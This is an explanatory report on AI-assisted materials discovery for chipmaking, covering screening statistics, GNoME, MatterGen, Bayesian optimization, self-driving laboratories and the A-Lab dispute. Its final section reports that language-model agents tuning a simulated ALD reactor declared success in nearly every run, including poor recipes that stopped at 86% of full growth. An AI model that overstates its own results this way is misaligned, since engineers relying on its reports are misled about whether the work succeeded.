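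By late 2026, many pretrained models were available. *Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need* (2026) tested 128 of them, from 22 families, on 2,000 structures from semiconductors and their interfaces. It then used an accurate but slow model, without retraining it, to generate the energies and forces needed to train smaller, faster models. A company that does the same needs DFT mainly for checking, which avoids much of the DFT computation that SAIT needed in 2023.

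### Screening and false alarms

Virtual screening uses the cheapest test on the most materials and more expensive tests only on those that pass. How well this works depends on how rare good materials are. If 10 out of 10,000 materials are good, a model that catches 90% of the good ones and wrongly passes 5% of the rest will send the laboratory 9 good materials and about 500 bad ones. Fewer than 2% of the materials the laboratory tests will then be good.

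The table shows how the list changes with the model's accuracy.

| Good materials caught | Others wrongly passed | Materials to test | Good ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 509 | 9 |
| 100% | 5% | 510 | 10 |
| 90% | 1% | 109 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 15 | 5 |

Even the first model is useful, since a material from its list is about 18 times as likely to be good as one picked at random. But researchers have to reduce false alarms to shorten the list. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% saves 400 tests, while catching the last good material adds one success.

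A second filter with the same accuracy would cut the 509 materials to about 33, of which 8 would be good, if its errors were independent of the first one's. But if the first filter is a network trained on DFT and the second is DFT itself, the second removes only the errors the network made in reproducing DFT's results, so a material that DFT wrongly rates as good passes both.

Ruling out most candidate materials by computer also doesn't establish Samsung's 80% cut in experiments. In the example, the model removes 95% of the 10,000 materials, but no laboratory would have made all of them. If experienced chemists would have tested 200, the model's list of 509 means more tests, although it may also contain more good materials.

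SAIT has supported this kind of search for at least ten years. *Design of efficient molecular organic light-emitting diodes by a high-throughput virtual screening* (Gómez-Bombarelli, Aguilera-Iparraguirre and colleagues, 2016), which SAIT funded, describes a search for molecules that emit light in displays, particularly blue light. The researchers built a library of 1.6 million molecules by combining 110 electron-donating fragments, 105 electron-accepting ones and 7 bridges. This was too many for a version of DFT that handles light emission, so they ran it on 40,000 molecules chosen at random and trained a neural network on the results. They used the network to rank the rest, ran DFT on the most promising, and retrained the network as results came in. In total, they ran DFT on over 400,000 molecules.

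Groups of two to six chemists then narrowed the selection by rating nearly 2,500 molecules in batches of about a hundred, considering how novel each one was and how easy it would be to make. Each batch took a chemist around four hours. The study reports laboratory tests of four molecules. The best device emitted 22 photons for every 100 electrons that entered it, and the other three emitted between 12 and 21. Two of the molecules differ only in the position of one atom in a ring, and DFT correctly predicted that one would fluoresce much more strongly.

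Samsung funded the work, and scientists from SAIT and Samsung Research America helped design the molecules and judge whether chemists could make them. A SAIT chemist synthesised three of the four.

DFT predicted the colours of molecules in solution well, with an average error of 7 nanometres in wavelength, but the colours in a working device could differ a lot. One molecule emitted blue light at 451 nanometres in solution, exactly as predicted, but its peak moved to 501 nanometres, close to green, in the device. All four devices peaked between 501 and 524 nanometres, although the search had concentrated on blue. The solid film around a molecule changed the result, and the surroundings usually matter even more in a chip.

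Since SAIT was already backing searches that combined neural networks with DFT in 2016, Samsung's five-year baseline may well include some computer screening.

### Stability on paper

A search for crystals has to check first whether a material would hold together. The usual measure is the energy above the convex hull, which compares a material with the lowest-energy mixture of competing substances that has the same overall composition:

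$$E_{\text{above hull}} = E - \min \sum_j w_j E_j$$

$E_j$ is the energy per atom of competing substance $j$, and $w_j$ is the share of the atoms in that substance. All other energies are also per atom. The name comes from a graph of energy against composition, on which the most stable substances form a convex lower boundary.

An imaginary oxide, ABO₃, could split into AO and BO₂. If AO has an energy of −3.0 electronvolts per atom and BO₂ has −3.5, the mixture has −3.3, since two-fifths of the atoms are in AO. If ABO₃ has an energy of −3.25, it lies 0.05 electronvolts per atom above the hull and could lower its energy by splitting. At −3.4, it would be stable and become part of the hull.

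Materials above the hull can still exist. Diamond has a slightly higher energy than graphite at normal pressure, but it turns into graphite too slowly to notice. Chip researchers regularly make the form of hafnium oxide that can hold an electric polarisation, although Gu and colleagues put its energy about 0.05 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable form. For this reason, many searches include materials up to 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull.

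Conversely, a material on the hull may be impossible to make. The hull compares finished substances, not the reactions that produce them, and another compound may form faster and use up the ingredients. The hull also includes only the competing compounds that researchers have thought to calculate, usually at absolute zero. *The Future of Material Scientists in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that chemists have no general equation for predicting whether they can synthesise a material. Samsung faces stricter conditions still, because the material has to form as a thin film, from vapour, at a temperature the rest of the chip can withstand.

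### GNoME and MatterGen

Google's AI lab, DeepMind, ran the largest search for stable crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration). The researchers generated possible crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones, and used a neural network to predict which would be stable. They checked its selections with DFT and trained it on the results before the next round. After six rounds, DFT confirmed over 80% of the selections when the network was given the crystal's structure, up from less than 6% at the start.

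GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier catalogues. Only 381,000 were still stable when the new structures were also compared with one another, about eight times the 48,000 stable crystals already catalogued. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures. This shows that some of the predictions were right, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. The 80% figure measures how often the network's predictions agreed with DFT calculations, not with laboratory results.

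In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the catalogue and found little that was at once new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known compound. More than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the total, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium or technetium. One fluoride entry has so much fluorine that some of it sits in the crystal as separate fluorine molecules, which they considered very unlikely at normal pressure.

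Their main objection concerns nearly interchangeable elements, such as hafnium and zirconium. In a real crystal, these usually occupy the same kinds of sites at random, but a DFT calculation on a small box has to give each atom a fixed place. The calculation also leaves out the effect of temperature, which favours disorder. At 1,000 kelvin, mixing two metals at random in equal parts lowers the free energy by about 0.06 electronvolts per metal atom. In an oxide where a third of the atoms are metals, that is 0.02 electronvolts per atom, almost twice GNoME's average prediction error of 0.011. The catalogue can therefore list several ordered versions of what would be a single disordered material in a furnace.

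Counts of candidate materials can be seriously misleading because a computer can list different arrangements of the same atoms as separate entries. Hafnium-zirconium oxide, one of the main dielectrics for new memory chips, could appear dozens of times. Samsung could reach five times as many candidates this way without finding a new material. Cheetham and Seshadri criticized the method but called it promising, and they wanted its developers to build in more chemical knowledge. A filter for radioactive elements would be easy to add, but atomic disorder is much harder to calculate for hundreds of thousands of compounds.

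A generative model proposes structures with a wanted property instead of testing a list. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) presented MatterGen, a Microsoft model based on the same principle as AI image generators. In training, an algorithm gradually scrambles known crystals by displacing their atoms, distorting the repeating box and hiding which element is where, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To generate a crystal, the network starts from a random arrangement and removes the disorder step by step. Further training on crystals with a known property, such as the band gap, lets a user request a particular value.

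About 75% of MatterGen's structures were within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull, but only 3% were below it. The model was particularly good at finding materials with extreme properties. With a limit of 180 DFT calculations of stiffness, it found 106 structures that met a target for very stiff materials, while screening known materials found 40.

For the laboratory test, Zeni and colleagues generated 8,192 structures for each of four stiffness values, filtered them down to 75 and chose four to make. One attempt succeeded and produced TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The model had put the metal atoms in fixed places, but in the real material they were disordered, the problem Cheetham and Seshadri had described.

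The target for its bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, was 200 gigapascals. Four measurements gave an average of 158 and a maximum of 169. The study reports a result within 20% of the target, but only the maximum is that close. The researchers preferred the maximum because their powder sample probably contained pores. One success in four attempts is encouraging for a first test, but four attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate.

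MatterGen was trained on crystals with at most 20 atoms in the repeating unit. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* used the model to generate 12,800 structures and found it unreliable for larger units. Models of this type did well on oxides and nitrides, which are common in the databases and matter most for chips. They did much worse on carbides and compounds rich in rare-earth elements.

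### Dielectrics and wiring metals in 2026

The 2026 study closest to Samsung's problem is by Gu and colleagues at Incheon National University in South Korea, who took a computer search as far as thin films. They used MatterGen to generate 10,000 structures of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen, and relaxed them with a machine-learned potential. Of these, 2,212 were within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull, and 991 of those also had about two oxygen atoms per metal atom, as a good insulator of this type should. A second network then estimated their band gaps and the electronic part of their dielectric constants. It predicted that more zirconium would raise the dielectric constant and shrink the band gap.

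To test this, the team deposited three films about 4.5 nanometres thick with a variant of ALD. As the hafnium share of the metal fell from 64% to 50% and then to 25%, the measured $k$ rose from 18.5 to 29.1 and then to 31.2. The band gap fell from about 4.78 to 4.72 electronvolts. X-ray measurements showed that the crystal structure changed broadly as predicted.

These results show that calculations on perfect crystals can give the right trend for a film thin enough for a memory cell. However, hafnium-zirconium oxide was a favourable case. Researchers have studied it for years, and Gu and colleagues chose it because they could compare their predictions with existing data. About 70% of the 991 structures contained equal amounts of the two metals, reflecting what was already in the databases. The band-gap network had an average error of 0.365 electronvolts against DFT, six times the difference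 between the films, so it could show a trend across hundreds of structures but not rank two similar ones. The study also doesn't compare the number of experiments with the number a team without AI would have needed, which is the comparison that matters for Samsung's target.

*Deep-Learning-Accelerated Dopant Selection for High-k HfO2 Dielectrics* (2026) used only computation to compare adding yttrium, silicon or aluminium to hafnium oxide, at 2% to 20% of the atoms. Overall, it recommended 6% to 10% yttrium in one crystal form, while aluminium in another form gave the steadiest band gap. A ranking like this could save a development team many trial films. But the study predicts only the electronic part of the dielectric constant, and most of hafnium oxide's constant comes from the ionic part.

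Searches for new compounds have predicted much higher values of $k$. *Expanding the extreme-k dielectric materials space through physics-validated generative reasoning* (2026) describes DielecMIND, a system that reasons step by step from design rules to propose compositions, which DFT then evaluates. It identified nine candidates, five of which were new materials with $k$ above 150, increasing the number of known materials in that range by about 35%.

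DielecMIND's two highest-ranked compounds are Ba₂TiHfO₆ and PbSrTi₂O₆. These formulas could also describe equal mixtures of familiar oxides, such as lead titanate and strontium titanate, whose metals normally mix at random. The objection to GNoME's ordered crystals may therefore apply to these compounds too. Materials with a high $k$ as large crystals also often have a lower $k$ as thin films. Strontium titanate's $k$ is about 300 in bulk, but usually only a fraction of that in films a few nanometres thick.

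*Scalable Dielectric Tensor Predictions for Inorganic Materials using Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2026) screened a large set of known structures and identified a bromide of zirconium and indium with a $k$ of about 195 and a band gap of 2.4 electronvolts. The gap is less than half that of hafnium oxide, so a thin film would probably leak too much for a DRAM capacitor. Many bromides also react with water, and if this one does too, it would be awkward to deposit by ALD. A search that ranks materials only by $k$ and band gap cannot detect sensitivity to water.

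Researchers can screen metals for wiring by multiplying each metal's bulk resistivity by the average distance an electron travels in it between collisions. The lower the product, the less the metal's resistivity rises in narrow lines. Ruthenium's product is about a quarter lower than copper's.

In *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects*, Maeng, Lim and colleagues (2026) screened 2,106 compounds of ruthenium with up to three other elements. They found 61 that looked promising for both low resistance in narrow lines and good reliability.

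A companion search, *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials* (Maeng, 2026), shows how much such a count depends on the threshold. It selected 13 candidates from 143 cobalt compounds, but only six were strictly better than copper on the bulk measures. Maeng allowed a margin for the other seven because they might be easier to integrate or more reliable, which is sensible but more than doubled the number of candidates. Neither study accounts for how hard it is to deposit a compound of several elements evenly in a trench 10 nanometres wide.

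Machine-learned potentials have made very broad searches routine. The review *Low-Dimensional Materials* describes a search of more than 150,000 structures for materials built from weakly bound sheets or chains. It found 3,057 materials with sheets, a type that SAIT is studying for future chips. Of all the materials found, 887 looked like they could be peeled into thin layers and were missing from earlier databases.

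### Films, interfaces and reactions

The searches above mostly cover perfect crystals, but many chip materials have no regular structure. An amorphous film, such as the boron nitride that SAIT has studied for wiring, has no repeating unit for a program to start from. Researchers usually model such a film by simulating a crystal being melted and quickly cooled. These simulations typically cool the material by 3,000 degrees in a tenth of a nanosecond, trillions of times as fast as ordinary cooling in a furnace. A film grown by ALD never melts, so its atoms may settle differently, and it may contain hydrogen or carbon left over from the precursors.

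Defects are difficult to simulate because they are rare. Removing one oxygen atom from SAIT's box of 96 atoms leaves 1 in 64 oxygen sites empty. A real film may leak because of one empty site in 100,000, and matching that concentration would take a box of 150,000 atoms. A machine-learned potential can simulate that many atoms, but not how the defect traps or carries electrons. Researchers have to calculate those effects separately, with DFT on a small box, and then estimate how a few defects affect the whole film.

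A potential may also predict wrong forces at interfaces, where two materials meet and atoms have unusual neighbours, if its training data included few such arrangements. Training on the right interface helps a lot. Cvitkovich, Fehringer and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Force Field for Thermal Oxidation of Silicon*, trained a potential to simulate oxygen turning a silicon surface into silicon dioxide. The resulting structures agreed with quantum-mechanical calculations and experiments, and were far better than those from an older, hand-built force field.

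*Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need* describes a way to train such specialised potentials with fewer resources. Its interface simulations cover how strongly copper sticks to diamond and how heat crosses between two semiconductors. They don't model electrons, so they can't predict whether a dielectric will leak at its electrode.

Deposition is harder still, because it depends on chemical reactions that can take seconds. A simulation of moving atoms advances by about a millionth of a nanosecond per step, so simulating one second takes 10¹⁵ steps. A computer running a thousand steps per second would need more than 30,000 years. Researchers instead calculate the energy barriers of individual reactions, but they can do that only for reactions they have thought of, so they may miss one that leaves carbon in the film.

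This limits what AI can do for ALD precursors. The search for light-emitting molecules is a partial model. Those molecules also had to evaporate, so Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues limited their size, and chemists judged whether they could be made. But colour depends mainly on the molecule itself, while a precursor also has to react cleanly with a surface. Gu and colleagues didn't have to solve this problem, because they used two existing precursors and a deposition process they had developed earlier. A team working with a new metal might have neither a precursor nor a process.

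## Laboratory experiments in which AI chooses or runs the tests

Even if a computer predicts that an oxide is stable, a team still has to run experiments to find the right deposition temperature and how long to pulse each precursor. Samsung's reported target of cutting experiments by over 80% depends largely on how well AI can choose those tests. In published studies, AI often reduces the number of experiments by that much compared with choosing them at random. Very few studies compare AI with skilled people, and the reductions in those are mostly smaller.

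### How Bayesian optimization chooses a test

A laboratory that uses Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to pick the next experiment, runs it, adds the result to the data, and repeats the process.

Researchers call the model a surrogate because it stands in for the real process. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted result $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for every untested setting $x$. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so the uncertainty is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

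The team also needs a rule for picking the next test. One widely used rule is to choose the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, $f^*$:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \big(\mu(x)-f^*\big)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-f^*}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. The formula averages the improvement over the model's predicted distribution of results, counting any result worse than $f^*$ as zero improvement. A setting can therefore score well because its predicted result is good or because the prediction is very uncertain.

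Suppose a team has deposited three films at different temperatures, using fifty ALD cycles for each. The film made at 200 degrees Celsius is 4.0 nanometres thick, the one made at 250 is 4.6 and the one made at 300 is 4.4. The team wants to find the temperature that gives the thickest film, so that the factory needs fewer cycles. It knows the precursor stays intact over the whole range. The table gives invented but plausible predictions of the thickness, in nanometres, at four untested temperatures.

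| Temperature | Predicted thickness | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 °C | 4.40 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 260 °C | 4.62 | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| 275 °C | 4.60 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| 325 °C | 4.00 | 0.40 | 0.012 |

The highest predicted thickness is at 260 degrees, but the rule selects 275, where the prediction is almost as high and much less certain. Suppose the film grown there is 4.7 nanometres thick. The team adds this result and refits the model, which now predicts a maximum of 4.71 near 270 degrees, with an uncertainty of 0.04. The expected improvement there is only about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the width of an atom, so the team can stop after four films instead of growing the 26 needed to test every five degrees from 200 to 325.

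An engineer who looked at the first three films would probably have tried 275 degrees too. Bayesian optimization is more useful when a recipe has eight or ten settings that affect one another, because nobody can picture the results in that many dimensions.

### Faster than what?

The usual measure of the saving is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number needed with AI:

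$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{AI}}}, \qquad \text{saving} = 1 - \frac{1}{AF}$$

An 80% cut in experiments corresponds to an acceleration factor of 5. A factor of 2 saves 50%, and a factor of 10 saves 90%.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 33 acceleration factors from research on self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots run them. The factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. An 80% cut, equivalent to a factor of 5, is not unusual in this research, since 21 of the 33 factors are 5 or higher.

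However, only seven of the 33 figures come from studies that ran both the AI's search and the reference search as physical experiments. Nineteen come from replaying searches on tables of earlier results, and seven from computer models. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a benchmark that their own algorithm wins. Of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues found by searching for self-driving laboratories, only 40% directly compared the laboratory's performance with an alternative.

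The reference method matters even more. In most of the 33 cases, it was random testing or some kind of evenly spaced sampling. If an algorithm finds a good recipe in 40 experiments, the saving depends entirely on what the team would have done otherwise, as these invented numbers show.

| Reference method | Experiments needed | Acceleration factor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 600 | 15 | 93% |
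| Random testing | 200 | 5 | 80% |
| Skilled engineer | 60 | 1.5 | 33% |

Samsung's engineers don't choose deposition settings at random. If the company measures its 80% target against their past work, the target is much harder to reach than the same figure in most of the literature, which uses random selection as the baseline.

Only two of the 33 figures include a comparison with people. In one study, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best synthesis temperature in a simple model, while Bayesian optimization needed ten, a factor of 1.3. In the other, a search for battery electrolytes, random testing was 1.3 times as fast as a human, and the algorithm was six times as fast as random testing.

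Adesiji and colleagues also describe a contest in which Bayesian optimization and 50 expert chemists looked for good conditions for a chemical reaction. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

The speedup also depends on the result that both methods have to reach. One group compared an algorithm with a grid of 600 designs for a tough mechanical structure. The algorithm was 18 times as fast at matching the best design on the grid, but 56 times as fast when the goal was the algorithm's own best result.

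In the studies that Adesiji and colleagues surveyed, the algorithm's advantage over random testing peaked after 10 to 20 experiments for each setting it could vary. It then shrank because random testing had also covered much of the range. For an ALD recipe with four settings, the peak would come after 40 to 80 experiments, far more than the four per candidate that Samsung's targets could imply.

### Engineers against algorithms

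The most detailed comparison of algorithms with chip engineers comes from Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) had people and algorithms compete on a simulator to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with a plasma. Players chose eleven settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and had to bring six measures of the result within tight limits as cheaply as possible. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, based on actual costs. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

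Three senior and three junior process engineers, all with doctorates, took part. The best senior engineer met the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. The engineers improved their recipes quickly at first but then struggled to get all six measures right at once.

Kanarik and colleagues tested three kinds of Bayesian optimization, with 100 runs each. The algorithms started with no information about the process, so each run began with 32 random recipes, which alone cost at least $32,000. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers normally stopped a run once it had cost $105,000, but they let one continue, and it took $739,000 to reach the target.

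The algorithms did much better when they took over from the engineer partway. They received all the engineer's data up to one of five handover points, along with a narrower range for each setting. With the earliest handover, the combination still usually cost more than the engineer alone. With the third, the best algorithm reached the target for a median total of $52,000, about half the engineer's cost. Later handovers cost more because the engineer's fine-tuning was expensive and gave the algorithm little useful information.

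The number of experiments probably fell somewhat more than the cost. Engineers ran an average of four recipes per batch, at $1,250 per recipe, while the algorithms ran one at a time, at $2,000 per recipe. At those prices, the expert's $105,000 paid for about 84 recipes, and the combination's $52,000 paid for 26 to 42. The acceleration factor was therefore roughly 2 to 3, which means 50% to 69% fewer experiments. This is a large saving over an expert but less than 80%, and running recipes one at a time can also lengthen the schedule.

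The simulator covered a familiar kind of etching, and a real machine would add drift and variation between wafers. An algorithm that started with data from similar processes could probably take over earlier and save more, but engineers have less experience to pass on when the material is new. Kanarik and colleagues also expect trust to be a problem. The engineers almost always changed one or two settings at a time so that they could explain the result, while the algorithms changed many at once with no explanation.

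AI-run experiments can also produce rules that engineers can apply by hand. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* used Bayesian optimization to tune four settings for growing gallium oxide films by sputtering, a method that knocks atoms off a solid block and onto the wafer. The researchers drew a simple growth rule from the results, and a person who used it to tune the process by hand, one setting at a time, nearly matched the algorithm's best film after 58 runs. If such rules carry over to similar materials, an AI-run search could reduce the number of experiments needed in later projects that don't use AI.

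### Searches that AI slowed down

Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, tested how much the saving depends on the goal. They used four collections, each with 2,121 metal-oxide catalysts made by mixing up to four of six metals in steps of 10%. Every catalyst had already been measured, so the researchers could simulate a search many times without new laboratory work. They counted the best 1% of each collection, or 21 catalysts, as good.

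At each step, an algorithm predicted the performance of all untested catalysts and picked the one with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\mu + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma$$

It picked the highest prediction when $\lambda = 1$ and the most uncertain one when $\lambda = 0$, and it balanced the two at values in between.

Random selection needed about 70 tests for an even chance of finding one of the 21 good catalysts, and the best of three models needed a third as many. The saving could hardly have been much larger, because random selection needed so few tests and the models needed 10 to 40 results before their predictions were reliable. AI saved much more when the goal was to find all the good catalysts. It was routinely 3 to 10 times as fast as random testing, and up to 20 times as fast in some settings.

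Some algorithms slowed the search down. With $\lambda = 0$, the algorithm took longer than random testing to find good catalysts. When the goal was a model that could predict the performance of the whole collection, algorithms that favoured promising catalysts did worse than random testing because they gathered too little data on poor ones. In the worst cases, Rohr and colleagues found acceleration factors well below 0.05, meaning the algorithm needed more than 20 times as many tests as random selection.

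Samsung wants many more candidates, and AI helped most with finding many good materials. But the data from such a search may be poorly suited to training a general model, which Samsung would need if it is to run very few experiments on each new compound. To find candidates and also train such a model, Samsung would have to test some films that look unpromising.

Even the large factors applied only to part of the work. A printer made Rohr and colleagues' catalysts in whole collections, which were then heated together for ten hours and aged together for two. AI reduced only the number of measurements, which the laboratory made one by one. Similarly, measuring only ten of the fifty small capacitors on a wafer saves forty measurements but still requires making the whole wafer.

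### Samsung's robotic chemist

SAIT has built its own self-driving laboratory, for organic molecules rather than films. *AI-driven robotic chemist for autonomous synthesis of organic molecules* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, called Synbot. A user enters a molecule, and software plans a reaction that should produce it. The software then selects a catalyst, a base, a solvent and a ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst's metal and changes how it behaves). Robots mix and heat the ingredients and analyse small samples as the reaction proceeds. The software uses the results to decide whether to continue, try another recipe or switch to a different reaction.

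SAIT tested Synbot on three molecules that chemists had already made, after removing them from its training data. The table compares the share of starting material that reacted under the published recipe with SAIT's target. For the third molecule, SAIT had to replace a ligand it could not obtain.

| Molecule | Published recipe | Target | Successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86.5% | 91.5% | 1st with a new reaction, 9th with the published one |
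| Second | 15.0% | 70% | 36th |
| Third | 50.9% | 80% | 42nd |

The differences in results between the molecules are consistent with how much earlier data Synbot had on each type of reaction. The first molecule needs a type that made up 158,609 of the 814,687 examples in Synbot's training data, while the other two need a type with only 17,705 examples. For those two, the software's first suggestions mostly failed, and it had to rely more on Bayesian optimization.

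Ha and colleagues report that Synbot needed to try fewer than 1% of the possible recipes, but SAIT did not measure how many trials a chemist would have needed. The paper also reports that Synbot was at least six times as efficient as a human, based on Synbot running 12 reactions in 24 hours and an assumption that a researcher can run two a day. That comparison measures how many experiments the robot can run and does not show whether AI reduces the number a project needs.

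A machine like Synbot could help make the organic molecules in ALD precursors and resists. In 2023, however, Synbot carried out only the reaction, and SAIT was still adding the purification steps, which are very important for precursors.

### A-Lab and the dispute over new materials

The best-known self-driving laboratory for inorganic materials is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The researchers took the targets from DFT calculations in a public database and checked them against predictions from Google DeepMind, the developer of GNoME.

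A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. If none gave a product that was at least half the target compound, a second algorithm took over. It recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and which intermediates they formed. If a new recipe would lead to an intermediate already observed in A-Lab, that recipe didn't need further testing. This shortened the list of possible recipes by up to 80%, which happens to match Samsung's figure. But the 80% reduction was the best case among the targets, and the comparison was with testing every recipe on the list.

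According to the corrected version of the paper, A-Lab made 36 of its 57 target compounds. It tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them worked. Thirty of the 36 compounds came from the recipes based on earlier publications. The second algorithm improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all. Slow reactions probably caused 11 of the 17 outright failures. The researchers made two of those 11 compounds by regrinding the powder by hand and heating it more strongly, which A-Lab could not do.

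Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 43 reported products, including the two made with human help, and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none was a new material. They thought two-thirds were probably known compounds in which two metals mix at random, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME's catalogue.

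The dispute is partly about how to read X-ray data. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks, and software identifies a compound by fitting calculated patterns to the measured one. An ordered crystal often produces a few weak peaks that a disordered one lacks. If the two metals in the crystal have nearly the same number of electrons, X-ray data may not distinguish the two versions. Leeman and colleagues found that A-Lab's automated analysis often failed to detect such differences or to identify a mixture of known compounds that explained the pattern better.

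Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, first replied on LinkedIn. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he conceded that a human could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in a formal correction, *Author Correction*, that "new" had meant new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the data by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

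The correction doesn't settle the whole dispute, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different and often familiar material. By either count, A-Lab showed that robots can make many inorganic compounds quickly without people choosing each step, but it did not show that it can discover dozens of new materials in 17 days. The original claim still appears, for instance in the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*.

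An independent test suggests that the predictions themselves are often the weak point. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable, by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Only three previously unreported compounds formed in a predicted, ordered structure. Ten other targets formed versions with their elements mixed at random, and many separated into several substances. The researchers also point out that chemists had already made the compound from MatterGen's laboratory test, disordered TaCr₂O₆, in 1971.

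Di Gianluca and colleagues contrast this with an earlier project in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected. That team had searched a single family of compounds that chemists understood well. In another project, none of 15 predictions worked. Samsung could probably raise its own success rate by keeping to familiar oxides and nitrides, but it would find fewer materials that differ much from the ones it already uses.

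Mistakes in identifying materials would inflate Samsung's count of confirmed candidates. A film a few nanometres thick also scatters far fewer X-rays than a spoonful of powder, so automated analysis would have weaker data. An electrical test is a useful check because it shows whether a capacitor holds its charge or leaks, regardless of how the software identified the crystal.

### Thin films and language-model agents

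Recent work on ALD mostly concerns pulse times. A pulse has to be long enough for precursor molecules to fill all the reactive sites on the surface, but a longer one wastes time and expensive precursor. Navabi and Takoudis (2026), in *Tuning of Atomic Layer Deposition Pulse Time through Physics-Informed Bayesian Active Learning*, built a simple formula for this filling into a Gaussian process:

$$y(x) = \frac{G_{\max} K x}{1 + K x}$$

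Here $y$ is the growth from a pulse of length $x$, $G_{\max}$ is the most a pulse can add, and $K$ describes how readily the surface fills. The algorithm always tests the pulse time where its prediction is least certain, because the aim is to learn the whole curve. It then calculates how long a pulse must last to reach a given share of the maximum, which is $19/K$ for 95%.

In simulations, the algorithm took no more than five rounds and used a quarter to half as much precursor as a Gaussian process without the formula. The simulated process followed the same formula the algorithm assumed, which gave the algorithm an advantage. In a real experiment with titanium dioxide, it found accurate pulse times when the target was at least 95% of full growth but was less accurate for lower targets. Navabi and Takoudis did not compare the algorithm with an engineer.

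A built-in formula can mislead if it is wrong. Other ALD models assume instead that growth follows $1 - e^{-kx}$, which reaches 95% at about $3/k$. When $K$ and $k$ are equal, the two curves look the same for very short pulses, but their 95% points differ by a factor of more than six. A team that tests only short pulses could therefore choose a pulse that is far too short or far too long.

Some researchers have replaced such specialised algorithms with agents, language models that decide on actions and carry them out with software or machines. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) used agents based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models to tune a simulated ALD reactor. The agents received no information about the process except an initial guess for the pulse times. They needed about 5 to 26 tests on average, depending on the process and the guess. In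 all but one of the runs that Yanguas-Gil summarises for the five processes, the agent reported success.

Some of the recipes counted as successes were poor. In a slow process, the GPT-5 agent used 18 tests on average and stopped at only 86% of full growth when it started with pulses of 0.2 seconds. When it started with pulses of 2 seconds, it needed 8 tests and reached 99%. A good first guess reduced the number of tests and gave a better film, much as the engineer's early work helped the algorithms at Lam Research. Results also varied between identical runs. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

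Stopping at 86% would be a serious error for a DRAM capacitor. Precursor molecules reach the bottom of a deep hole last, so a pulse too short to coat even a flat surface fully will leave a thinner film at the bottom, or none. A laboratory can prevent this by using an independent measurement, rather than the agent's judgment, to determine whether a recipe works.

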